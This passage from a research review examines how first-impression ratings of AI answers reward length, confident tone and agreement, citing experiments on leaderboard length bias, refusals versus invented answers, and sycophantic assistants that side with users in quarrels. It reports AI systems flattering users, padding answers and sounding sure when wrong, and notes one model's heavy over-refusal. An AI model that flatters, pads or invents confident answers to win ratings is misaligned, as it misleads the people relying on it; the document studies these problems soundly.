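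The adjustment changed the ranking considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed first. Scale AI's own adjustment moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th when it corrected for length alone.

The result also depends on how the formula measures length. Scale AI uses the plain difference in tokens. AlpacaEval divides the difference by its standard deviation and then applies the tanh function, which levels off, so extra length beyond a certain point has almost no effect. The table compares the three measures before any rescaling, assuming a standard deviation of 500 tokens for AlpacaEval.

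| Lengths of A and B, in tokens | Arena | Scale AI | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 0.33 | 20 | 0.04 |
| 520 and 500 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.04 |
| 1,500 and 1,000 | 0.20 | 500 | 0.76 |
| 3,000 and 1,000 | 0.50 | 2,000 | 1.00 |

By Arena's measure, an increase from 20 to 40 tokens is a larger difference than an increase from 1,000 to 1,500. By the other two measures, the increase from 20 to 40 is trivial. A reader probably notices both increases, but the formula alone can't establish which should count more.

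Arena still uses a regression of this kind. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* made the code public, including the part that handles style. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* introduced a version that also counts emoji and classifies the tone of each answer on five levels. Arena reports that with those controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 dropped and Claude 3.7 rose. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added two further corrections in May 2026 for votes collected in the middle of ordinary chats. They adjust for a tendency to favour the answer on the left and for the advantage a model has when its company also made the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat.

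Correcting for the left-hand position is uncontroversial, because an answer is worth the same on either side of the screen. Length, however, can be related to an answer's quality. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question on which an assistant writes out its working, which makes the answer both longer and better. Because the regression doesn't measure the quality of the working, it attributes part of that quality's effect to length. An assistant that explains itself well can therefore rank lower than it deserves. For this reason, LMSYS calls the analysis observational and has proposed randomized trials of length and formatting.

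### When a preference is a symptom

Suppose someone changes one feature of an answer and nothing else. Let ΔF be the resulting change in the first rating and ΔV the change in experienced value, on the same scale. Raters' liking for the feature indicates a gap between first ratings and experienced value only if ΔF is greater than ΔV. The figures below are invented.

| Change to the answer | ΔF | ΔV | ΔF − ΔV |
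|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a missing step to a repair guide | +0.3 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| Adds a worked example to a maths explanation | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Adds background that the reader never uses | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Deletes "check this with a pharmacist" from a doubtful dose | +0.2 | −0.8 | +1.0 |

Readers like all four changes. They undervalue the first, because the missing step matters only when they reach that point in the job, and they value the second correctly. Only the third and fourth are symptoms. Votes on Arena and in Scale AI's service are evidence only about the first column, not the second, so even a very large weight on length can't show that people are making a mistake.

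A symptom does not always produce a reversal. Suppose padding adds an undeserved 0.4 to an answer's rating. A plain answer whose content is better by 0.6 would still win, but one whose content is better by only 0.3 would lose, and the pair would be reversed. Padding therefore does the most harm when two answers are similar in quality, which is also when a developer choosing between two good versions of an assistant most needs the ratings to be right.

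First-impression ratings and experienced value are hard to compare in practice because they often have different units, such as a score out of 5 and minutes saved. Researchers can get a common scale by asking the same question before and after use, or by asking people to estimate something that has a true value on the same scale, such as the chance that an answer is correct. When neither is possible, a change that raises ratings while an outcome measure stays flat or falls is still good evidence of a symptom.

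### Whether longer answers serve people worse

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir et al., 2024) was one of the first studies to compare how much people liked AI answers with whether the answers were correct. Kabir and colleagues checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. They judged 77% of the answers wordy and found incorrect information in 52%. Twelve programmers then compared some of these answers with human ones. They preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time, often because the answers seemed thorough and well written, and they overlooked ChatGPT's errors 39% of the time.

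Readers still preferred the human answer in most cases, so length alone does not explain their first ratings. The study also does not separate the effect of length from that of polish or of the errors themselves. It covers assistants from 2023, and its error rate is now only of historical interest, since today's models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Fluent detail may still distract some readers from mistakes, as it did in the study.

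Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, come closer to the test in the previous section because they compare two probabilities. Participants saw a question, a language model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Some questions were multiple-choice and others needed a short written answer. The researchers could compare each estimate with the truth and with the model's confidence, which they took from its internal probabilities.

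The experiments looked at two kinds of error. A *calibration gap* is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. If a model is right 70% of the time and its confidence averages 70%, but readers' confidence averages 85%, the gap is 15 points. A *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader who says 85% for every answer shows no discrimination, even if 85% of the answers are correct.

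Participants who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were correct. The models' internal probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than participants did, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and whether their wording expressed low, medium or high confidence. Readers were more confident in answers whose explanations were worded more confidently. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. For the extra length, then, ΔF is positive and ΔV, as far as correctness goes, is zero. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that a doubtful answer also sounded doubtful,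 both gaps became smaller.

This is the clearest evidence that length can be a symptom, but it concerns belief in an answer rather than ratings of its overall quality. A student may get more from a long explanation than a short one even when both reach the same correct answer. The participants also did not need the answers for anything.

A more recent experiment shows that explanations can help as well as harm. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 420 students answer 30 tricky questions on subjects such as physics and probability. An AI assistant then advised each student on five of them. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. Half the students could discuss each question with it for up to five minutes, and the rest saw only one line saying that this answer was correct.

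The last of the five questions was always one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. It talked 42% of students out of the right answer in conversation, where there was more text, with reasons and a chance to reply, compared with 17% when it gave only a single line.

On the first four questions, the assistant was right for some students and wrong for others. The acceptance rates below cover only students who received no feedback on their answers, and only questions on which the assistant disagreed with them.

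| | Assistant was right | Assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 25% | 32% |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

The single line gave students no way to tell good advice from bad. Conversation raised acceptance of right answers by 56 points and of wrong ones by 16, so something in the arguments must have helped the students judge. On these figures, explaining does more good than harm as long as the assistant is right in at least 22% of the disagreements. Jones and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and a conversation, unlike a longer written answer, lets the student ask questions. Still, the extra text here improved students' decisions and not only their opinion of the answer.

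Whether a longer answer serves people better thus depends on what the extra text contains. Working that the reader can check may expose an error, and including a step that a shorter repair guide would omit may save the reader an afternoon. Text that only makes the answer look thorough worsens the reader's judgment, because it removes a reason for doubt without adding evidence that the answer is correct.

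### Hedges, refusals and invented answers

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined collections of human preferences that developers use to train assistants. They found that raters were biased against hedges, which are phrases that express uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but". The models they tested seldom hedged, even when they were wrong. When the researchers prompted the models to say how confident they were, an average of 47% of the confident answers were incorrect. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such questions, but improving the models does not change raters' dislike of hedges.

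Hedges can still help the reader. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers contained first-person expressions of doubt, participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, but they got more questions right, having accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Hedging had the opposite effect to padding, lowering people's opinion of the system while improving their accuracy.

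An assistant that is unsure of its answer can also decline to give one. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults 18 questions with AI replies. Some replies were true and some contained invented information. Two or four of the replies, depending on the group, were refusals. In some groups the refusals included a brief reason, such as that the system had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5 and estimated the AI's confidence from 0 to 100.

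In the group that saw two unexplained refusals, satisfaction averaged 3.75 for true answers, 2.98 for invented ones and 1.23 for refusals. Participants also rated the invented answers as less accurate than the true ones (3.06 versus 3.86), so first ratings partly reflected whether an answer was true. But participants were still much more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals. Across the groups that saw refusals, they thought the AI was about 46 points more confident when it gave an answer, true or invented, than when it refused. The difference between true and invented answers was only about 10 points.

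Given these averages, an assistant aiming only to maximize satisfaction scores should answer every question, including those it is certain to get wrong. If p is the probability that its answer is right, its expected score for answering is 3.75p + 2.98(1 − p). This is always at least 2.98, while a refusal averages 1.23.

Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer −4, because the user acts on it and has to undo the damage. If the assistant's chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 80%. Below that threshold, refusing serves the user better, but answering earns the higher rating. If a wrong answer is worth −1 instead, the threshold drops to 50%. When an error does no harm, as with a casual question about a film, answering is always worth a try, and the ratings favor the response that serves the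 user better.

Nahar and colleagues did not have participants act on the answers, so their experiment shows the preference but not its consequences. They cite a study of the consequences by Kaate and colleagues (2025). In that study, when an AI-generated character invented an answer to a question that had none, users were more likely to get the question wrong, and they accepted the invented answer more than half the time.

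Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable, but only when they were rare. With two refusals among the 18 replies, a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

Refusals affected ratings of the whole system much less than ratings of single replies. At the end of the session, participants who had seen refusals rated the AI about as highly as those who had seen none, except that people with a strong dislike of uncertainty preferred the system that always answered. A developer would therefore see a large negative effect of refusals by asking only about individual replies, and almost none by asking only about the system.

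Refusing also has drawbacks. Nahar and colleagues mention a test in which one version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of invented answers but refused 57% of the questions it should have answered. Someone who needs the boiling point of ethanol and gets a refusal is right to be dissatisfied, and their low first rating matches the response's low experienced value.

An assistant's confidence is most useful when it varies with the chance of being right. For example, an assistant might answer 100 questions and get 80 right. It says it is sure of 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and unsure of the other 40, of which 23 are right. A user who checks only the 40 doubtful answers will catch 17 of the 20 errors. If the assistant sounded sure of every answer, or hedged on every answer, the user would have to check all 100 or accept 20 errors. A rater who reads only one answer cannot tell whether the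 assistant's confidence varies with its accuracy.

### What feedback does to a confident adviser

Psychologists who study human advice have found that confidence can backfire. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney et al., 2007), participants judged witnesses in a legal case. They found confident witnesses more believable at first. But when participants learned that a witness had made a mistake, the witness lost more credibility if he or she had been confident about the mistaken point, and the less confident witness could end up more credible.

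An example shows why this is reasonable. Suppose careful and careless advisers are equally common, and that when they say "I'm certain", careful ones are wrong 5% of the time and careless ones 40%. If an adviser says "I'm certain" and turns out to be wrong, the odds are 8 to 1 that he is careless. Now suppose that when they say "I think so", careful advisers are wrong 40% of the time and careless ones 50%. An error then shifts the odds only to 5 to 4. A confident mistake is much stronger evidence that an adviser is careless, but only to someone who finds out about it.

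*Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested that condition. In the first study, people learned how accurate the advisers had been. Confidence then helped accurate advisers, but confident advisers who had been inaccurate received low credibility ratings. In the second study, this information was either unavailable or cost money, and confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate. People were also less willing to pay to see the record of an adviser who sounded confident.

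A first rating resembles the second study because the rater usually does not yet know whether the answer is right. A confident answer can therefore get a higher score, and that score is not lowered later if the answer proves wrong.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues show how much this matters with AI assistants. In the first four of the five conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the last, it always disagreed with the student. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the first two experiments, students had been unsure about the last question, and the assistant was right about it for roughly half of them. In the third, described above, students had answered the last question correctly and confidently. The table gives the share of students who adopted the assistant's answer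 to the last question after discussing it.

| | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure students, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure students, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident students, with feedback | 67% | | 21% |
| Confident students, no feedback | 38% | | 48% |

Without feedback, it made no reliable difference to the assistant's persuasiveness whether it had given four right or four wrong answers in a row. Among confident students, the unhelpful assistant was more persuasive (48% against 38%), but that difference could easily be chance. With feedback, the assistant's record mattered a great deal, but 61% of the unsure students still followed an assistant they had just seen make four mistakes.

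Students' trust was high from the first conversation, although the researchers had expected it to start low and build up. It fell only when students saw evidence of errors. New users therefore start out trusting an assistant and continue to trust it if they get no feedback.

The students who got no feedback were partly aware of the errors but did not act on them. Asked afterwards how often the adviser had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, those in the second experiment gave the helpful assistant 3.0 and gave 4.0 to both the assistant that was wrong half the time and the one that was always wrong. Students in the first experiment, who got feedback, rated the three assistants 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6 respectively. Asking people for another rating later is thus not enough to correct their first one unless they have also learned how the advice turned out.

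Feedback also has a drawback. In the third experiment, the assistant's last piece of advice was always wrong, and 67% of confident students gave up a correct answer to follow it when the assistant had previously been helpful. Only 38% of students who had not been told how good its record was did so. Feedback taught people how far to trust the assistant in general, which is usually what they need, but it did not help them recognize the one time it was wrong.

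The students who received feedback got it immediately, and it was never ambiguous. Jones and colleagues point out that such feedback is unusual. A programmer whose code crashes learns within seconds that a confident answer was wrong, but someone who follows confident advice about a diet or a career may wait years for a result, and by then many other things will have influenced it. Someone who asks about history or a quarrel with a friend may never find out whether the answer was right.

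## Experiments on agreeable tone

An assistant can also please people by taking their side. A woman who asks whether she was right to skip her sister's wedding may prefer to hear that she was, and she will probably rate the answer before she next speaks to her sister. Researchers have varied how much an assistant agrees with people and recorded what those people thought of it. Some also recorded what people wrote or decided afterwards.

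These experiments use three kinds of measure. *Approval* covers opinions of the assistant, such as satisfaction, trust and the wish to use it again. *Felt benefit* is what people say they gained from the conversation, such as comfort or learning. *Outcome measures* are measured results, such as the score of an email the person wrote. People usually report approval and felt benefit as soon as the conversation ends, so both are first ratings, but their results don't always agree.

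### Warmth and sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with, flattering or validating users when independent judgment would serve them better. *Warmth* is a friendly and caring manner. The two often occur together, but an assistant can show either without the other. Suppose a man forgets his partner's birthday and asks an assistant whether she is overreacting. Most people would think he owes her an apology.

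| | Takes his side | Tells him to apologize |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "That sounds like a hard week, and you did nothing wrong." | "That sounds like a hard week. I do think you owe her an apology, though." |
| Plain | "You did nothing wrong." | "You owe her an apology." |

Of the four replies, only the two on the left are sycophantic, regardless of tone. If he had remembered the birthday and she was angry about the wrapping paper, the replies on the left might be correct.

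A researcher has to vary warmth and agreement separately to find out which of them people like. Suppose readers rate four replies to a man who describes a dispute. The replies that take his side score 4.5 when warm and 4.2 when plain, and the replies that tell him to apologize score 3.9 when warm and 3.1 when plain. Taking his side then adds 0.6 points to a warm reply and 1.1 to a plain one, an average of 0.85. Warmth adds 0.3 points to a reply that takes his side and 0.8 to one that tells him to apologize, an average of 0.55. A researcher who compared only the warm reply taking his side with the plain reply telling him to apologize would find a difference of 1.4 points but couldn't tell how much of it came from warmth.

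### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the readers had blamed the writer, the models affirmed the writer's actions 51% of the time on average.

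In the experiment, 804 people imagined themselves as the writer in one of four such disputes. Each read one reply that either affirmed what the writer had done or sided with the forum's verdict. Half the replies of each kind had a warm, human-like style and half had a neutral, machine-like one. Participants then wrote a message to the other person and rated how strongly they felt they were "in the right" and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologizing.

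In a second experiment, participants read neutral replies, and the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. In a third, people chatted with an assistant for eight turns about a real conflict of their own. The table shows how the sycophantic replies changed people's judgments compared with the other replies.

| Participants | Setting | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
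|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | +62% | −28% |
| 801 | Imagined dispute, "AI" or "human" reply | +43% | −21% |
| 800 | Live chat about a real conflict | +25% | −10% |

The replies' verdict affected both judgments, but their warm style and supposed source made no significant difference to either. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted the assistant more and were more inclined to use it again.

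The imagined disputes give stronger evidence of error because the forum's vote provides an outside standard, though a rough one, since the voters had read only the writer's account. The real conflicts had no such vote, and some of the people who came away feeling more in the right may have been right. People also stated their willingness to make amends only minutes after the reply, so their answers do not show who later apologized or whether an apology would have helped.

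The fairness of an assistant's judgment about a quarrel is close to a credence quality, because neither the assistant nor the rater has heard the other side. In the second experiment, the sycophantic replies had larger effects on participants who thought the adviser was objective. These participants presumably took the agreement as evidence about the quarrel, although the assistant would have agreed with them regardless of the facts.

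### Friendly delivery of false information

Tone seems to matter more when people are judging facts. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to try what they described as a new health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received a false answer in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that one of the answers was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People who got the more conversational version found the information more credible.

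The participants picked their questions from a list, so the assistant had no opinion of theirs to agree with. Every answer was false, so any credibility the friendly style added was undeserved, like the extra confidence people had in longer explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational style suppresses the common belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment.

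The researchers also tested ways of prompting people to check answers. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could choose whether to click it, and some saw neither the icon nor the button. The icon alone did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those given the choice clicked it. People who choose to check an answer may already doubt it, so the group that had to click is a fairer test of how checking affects trust.

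This result is compatible with that of Cheng and colleagues, who found no effect of warmth on people's judgments of a quarrel. Readers without medical knowledge have little besides how an answer sounds to help them judge what it says about ginger and cancer. When the subject is a quarrel, they also have the details and a clear verdict, so the wording may add little.

### More approval, but no detected difference in results

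Both of these experiments used material on which the assistant could be wrong. In ordinary tasks, a less agreeable assistant may lose approval without measurably helping or harming its users. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of the same language model. The baseline had no special instructions. The accuracy-first version was told to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence, while staying respectful. The mildly sycophantic version was told to look for reasons why the user might be right and to raise concerns very gently. The strongly sycophantic version was told to put agreement above accuracy.

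Naveed and Fain first tested the four versions without human participants. On ordinary exam questions, all four scored between 53% and 54%, so the instructions had not changed the model's ability to answer them. They then used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer. By the end, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. In one set of two-choice questions, the baseline also matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, whereas an impartial model would match it about half the time.

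In the first experiment with people, 200 participants each discussed three policy questions with one version of the assistant: whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day working week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They then rated the assistant on 5-point scales. In the second, 198 other people each wrote two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They drafted each email alone, then asked the assistant for feedback at least twice and revised the draft. A separate language model, which was not told who had used which version, graded the drafts from 0 to 5.

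| Version | Right answers after pressure | Respect, relative to accuracy-first | Satisfaction, relative to accuracy-first | Average gain in email score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | | | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

Participants found the accuracy-first version clearly less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the baseline. But Naveed and Fain found no difference in the quality of the emails people wrote with its help, after allowing for the quality of the first drafts. About 37% of the discussions changed a participant's opinion, with no reliable difference between versions.

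This result is limited evidence about value, because the experiment could have missed a worthwhile difference. Within the margin of error, final emails written with the accuracy-first version could have been anywhere from 0.13 points worse to 0.18 points better than those written with the baseline. Feedback of any kind raised scores by only 0.30 on average, so an advantage of 0.18 would have been useful. Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that the emails were fairly easy to write. They cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues (2026) in which sycophantic help could keep beginners from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. Agreement probably does more damage in that kind of task, because beginners start with false beliefs that the assistant can leave uncorrected, while a complaint about headphones involves few false beliefs.

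The accuracy and approval results also come from different tasks. Participants rated answers to policy questions, which had no correct answers, so none of them saw an assistant abandon a correct answer and then rated it highly. Naveed and Fain did not vary warmth and agreement separately either. They told the accuracy-first version to be respectful, but participants may still have disliked how it disagreed more than the disagreement itself.

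Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust. The baseline averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for improvement, and its replies were already agreeable. A developer guided by these ratings would have a reason to avoid the accuracy-first version but no reason to choose either sycophantic version over the baseline.

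The accuracy-first version may have received low ratings partly because participants more often became less confident in their opinion after talking to it. This happened in 13.9% of conversations with that version, compared with 3.6% with the baseline, although the difference among all four versions fell just short of statistical significance. A supporter of a four-day week who hears a good argument against it perhaps ought to become less sure, but is unlikely to feel well served by the conversation.

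### Liking one assistant and learning from another

People can recognize that a less agreeable assistant helped them and still like it less. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. Each of the 438 participants chose a problem in a romantic or other important relationship and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One chatbot validated the user's thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model on default settings.

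Participants who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart interpret as a sign of greater mental effort. The popular model had much the same effects as the validating chatbot, which fits Naveed and Fain's finding that their baseline was already agreeable.

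Users would have rated the validating chatbot higher if asked how much they liked the conversation, but the challenging one higher if asked how much they learned. Both questions produce first-impression ratings, so a developer could get a different ranking by changing the question, without waiting for anyone to act on the advice.

However, the word-game experiment showed that people can feel they have learned something when they have not. The longer replies are harder to dismiss because they record what participants did, but people whose views are under attack have to write more just to defend them. Lee points out that Hall and Hart did not measure whether anyone made a better decision, and that each participant had only one conversation.

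In a South Korean survey that Lee cites, 449 of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those 449, 17.8% said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey did not record how agreeable the assistants had been or how the decisions turned out.

### Feeling understood

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive experiments on agreement, five studies with 3,075 participants. The studies examined what people want from an assistant when they bring it a personal problem, what they get, and what happens to their other relationships. They compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The last two studies added a challenging assistant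 that questioned the user's views. The researchers gave all the assistants identical instructions on tone and style to try to hold warmth constant.

In the first study, 228 participants described a situation they wanted advice on and rated how important various kinds of support would be from either someone close to them or an AI system. None of them talked to an AI during the study. Participants wanted much more emotional support from people than from AI (a difference of 0.77 standard deviations), and more recognition of their strengths (0.64). They rated practical advice about equally important from either source.

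In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. Those who used the sycophantic one rated it 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognition, and felt more certain about what to do next. Ratings of practical advice and new perspectives were almost the same for both assistants. The sycophantic assistant therefore got higher ratings for the kinds of support that participants in the first study had mostly wanted from other people.

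The third study asked 592 people what they expected from discussing the same situation with a friend, partner or relative. After talking to the sycophantic assistant, they expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them, and more of them felt that they had already discussed it enough. Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations. Stopping there does no harm if the subject is a parking fine, but someone planning to cut off a brother might have benefited from another conversation.

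In the fourth study, 1,364 people either talked to one of the three assistants 12 times over three weeks or, as a control group, did not talk to one. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with users of the neutral assistant, users of the sycophantic one felt better after their conversations, found them more helpful and intended more strongly to follow the advice. They also came 0.37 points closer, on a 7-point scale, to preferring the AI to friends and family for advice.

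The sycophantic group reviewed its assistant well, but felt no more understood by other people than the neutral group did and was no more open to the possibility of being wrong. General mood did not differ reliably between the groups. Satisfaction with real-world social contact was slightly lower in the sycophantic group, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, although people spent as much time with others as before. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends seem slow to understand compared with an assistant that understands everything immediately. The lower score reflects how people felt about their friends, which may differ from how their friendships were going.

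In the final study, each of 500 participants described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with all three assistants, in random order and without labels. When asked which assistant they most wanted to continue talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, and those who picked the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

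This choice resembles a pairwise comparison with a third option, and a preference model trained on it would learn to reward agreement. But the researchers asked participants about continuing to talk, so it would be a mistake to treat the choice as a judgment of the advice. Participants did not say that the sycophantic assistant was the best guide to what they should do, and their reasons suggest that many did not think so.

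In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant, compared with a neutral one, did not make people blame the other person in a quarrel more or consider that person's perspective less. In their work on imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues compared the sycophantic reply with one that sided with the forum against the user. The difference they found may therefore come partly from criticism making people feel less in the right, and only partly from agreement making them feel more so. However, the two teams asked different questions, since a person can feel fully in the right without blaming anyone else.

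### When comfort is what the person came for

Some of the points that people award for kindness reflect value they received. Someone who writes to an assistant on the night after a funeral may want company more than information. If the reply consoles her, she has already had most of its value when she rates it. An expert quoted in TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* says that validation can help people accept their experiences and acknowledge pain, but she thinks it becomes dangerous when it enables harmful behaviour.

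A reply can be both honest and comforting. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant that always agrees gives a worried person comfort worth 1.0, but does her harm worth 2.0 whenever she is in the wrong and acts on its approval. An honest assistant with a plain manner gives comfort worth only 0.2 and never misleads her. If p is the chance that she is in the wrong, constant agreement is worth 1.0 − 2p, which is better than plain honesty if p is below 40%. If the honest assistant is also warm and gives comfort worth 0.7, constant agreement is better only if p is below 15%. Much of the case for sycophancy therefore depends on comparing it with honest replies that lack warmth.

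On this reasoning, points for warmth are often deserved, and points for agreement are deserved when the agreement is correct or harmless. Only some experimental designs can separate the two. Cheng and colleagues varied friendliness and agreement independently, which shows which one people respond to. Liao and Sundar used answers they knew to be false, so the quality of the answers cannot justify the extra trust. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes an experiment on political conversations with 1,183 people. Some of the chatbots that agreed or disagreed with participants supplied facts, while others only validated or objected. This design helps distinguish the effect of support from the effect of new information.

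Experiments also need a neutral comparison, as the work on quarrels illustrates, and a result measured in the same people who give the ratings. Naveed and Fain recommend studying accuracy, agreement and style within a single interaction, which would show whether users still prefer an agreeable assistant in a conversation where it gets something wrong.

Researchers would also need to know what each person wanted. Ibrahim and colleagues asked one group what support they valued and another what support they had received. A stronger design would ask people before the conversation whether they wanted comfort or an opinion, then randomly assign them a warm or plain reply that either took their side or did not. They would rate the reply right away and again after speaking to the other person in the dispute. People who wanted comfort might rate a warm reply highly both times, whether or not it took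 their side. People who wanted an opinion might think less of an agreeable reply after hearing the other side.

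## Studies that ask the same people again

Gebreegziabher and colleagues built BITE, the browser software in the example of Alice's summer trip, to collect people's first and later ratings of AI answers.

### A second score two days later

BITE uses a language model to sort conversations by topic. If a conversation concerns one of nine everyday topics, such as homework, shopping or travel, a window prompts the user to score it. When the user later opens a message in Gmail, the software checks whether the message is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation. The number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined must be above 0.5. Two texts with 60 distinct words each would have to share more than 40. If the message meets both conditions, a second window shows the original question and answer and prompts the user for new scores.

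The email is a rough sign that the user has done something with the answer, but a classmate's message about the same assignment could also open the window. A short booking confirmation would rarely share enough words with a long chat, so the rule probably favours emails that repeat much of the conversation.

Eight people, five of them students, used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and 71 of these received both sets of scores, on average 44 hours apart. The table shows how the scores changed on a 5-point scale.

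| Quality | Scores raised | Scores lowered | Average change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if scores had no real tendency to rise or fall. Only the fall in trust is statistically significant at the usual threshold of .05. A common correction for testing five qualities would lower the threshold to .01, and the fall in trust would no longer be significant. Many scores stayed the same, including about two thirds of those for accuracy.

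The counts are weaker evidence than they look because one person can contribute many of them. If the 29 changes in clarity had been independent, all of them going down by chance would have been as unlikely as 29 coin tosses landing the same way, and the p-value would have been far smaller than .068. The usual approximation gives .068 when only four people change and all four go down, so the test probably compared people, not individual scores.

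Homework made up 69% of the interactions BITE captured, shopping 9.6% and travel 5.8%, so the results provide little evidence about purchases or trips. BITE also missed conversations on phones, and two weeks is too short to see how advice about a career or a large purchase turns out.

### Why people changed their scores

In interviews, participants described three reasons for revising a judgment, one of which was trying the answer out. One participant cooked from a recipe that had looked useful, but she found parts of it confusing, turned to YouTube for help and was disappointed with the meal. She had not scored this recipe in BITE, so it is not one of the 71 pairs.

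People also changed their minds after checking an answer elsewhere. An estate agent relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and emailed it to colleagues with complete confidence. One of them told her that the policy was no longer in force, and she revised her rating after confirming this from another source. Checking could also raise scores. A teaching assistant who had discussed a school project with an AI assistant gave the conversation higher scores for relevance and accuracy after reading several research papers.

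Finally, people reconsidered a conversation when something reminded them of it, such as a related chat, a Slack message or BITE's questions. Answering those questions repeatedly made the woman with the recipe notice how readily the assistant affirmed her, and she concluded that she "shouldn't take every feedback too high".

A developer would need different remedies for these three cases. The estate agent could have found her mistake before sending the email, so a rater with ten minutes to look things up might have caught it too. Nobody could have tasted the meal in advance. The woman who noticed the flattery had neither used the answers nor checked them. She might not have changed her mind if nobody had kept asking her about them, so BITE may have caused some of the changes it recorded.

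### How much judgments change without use

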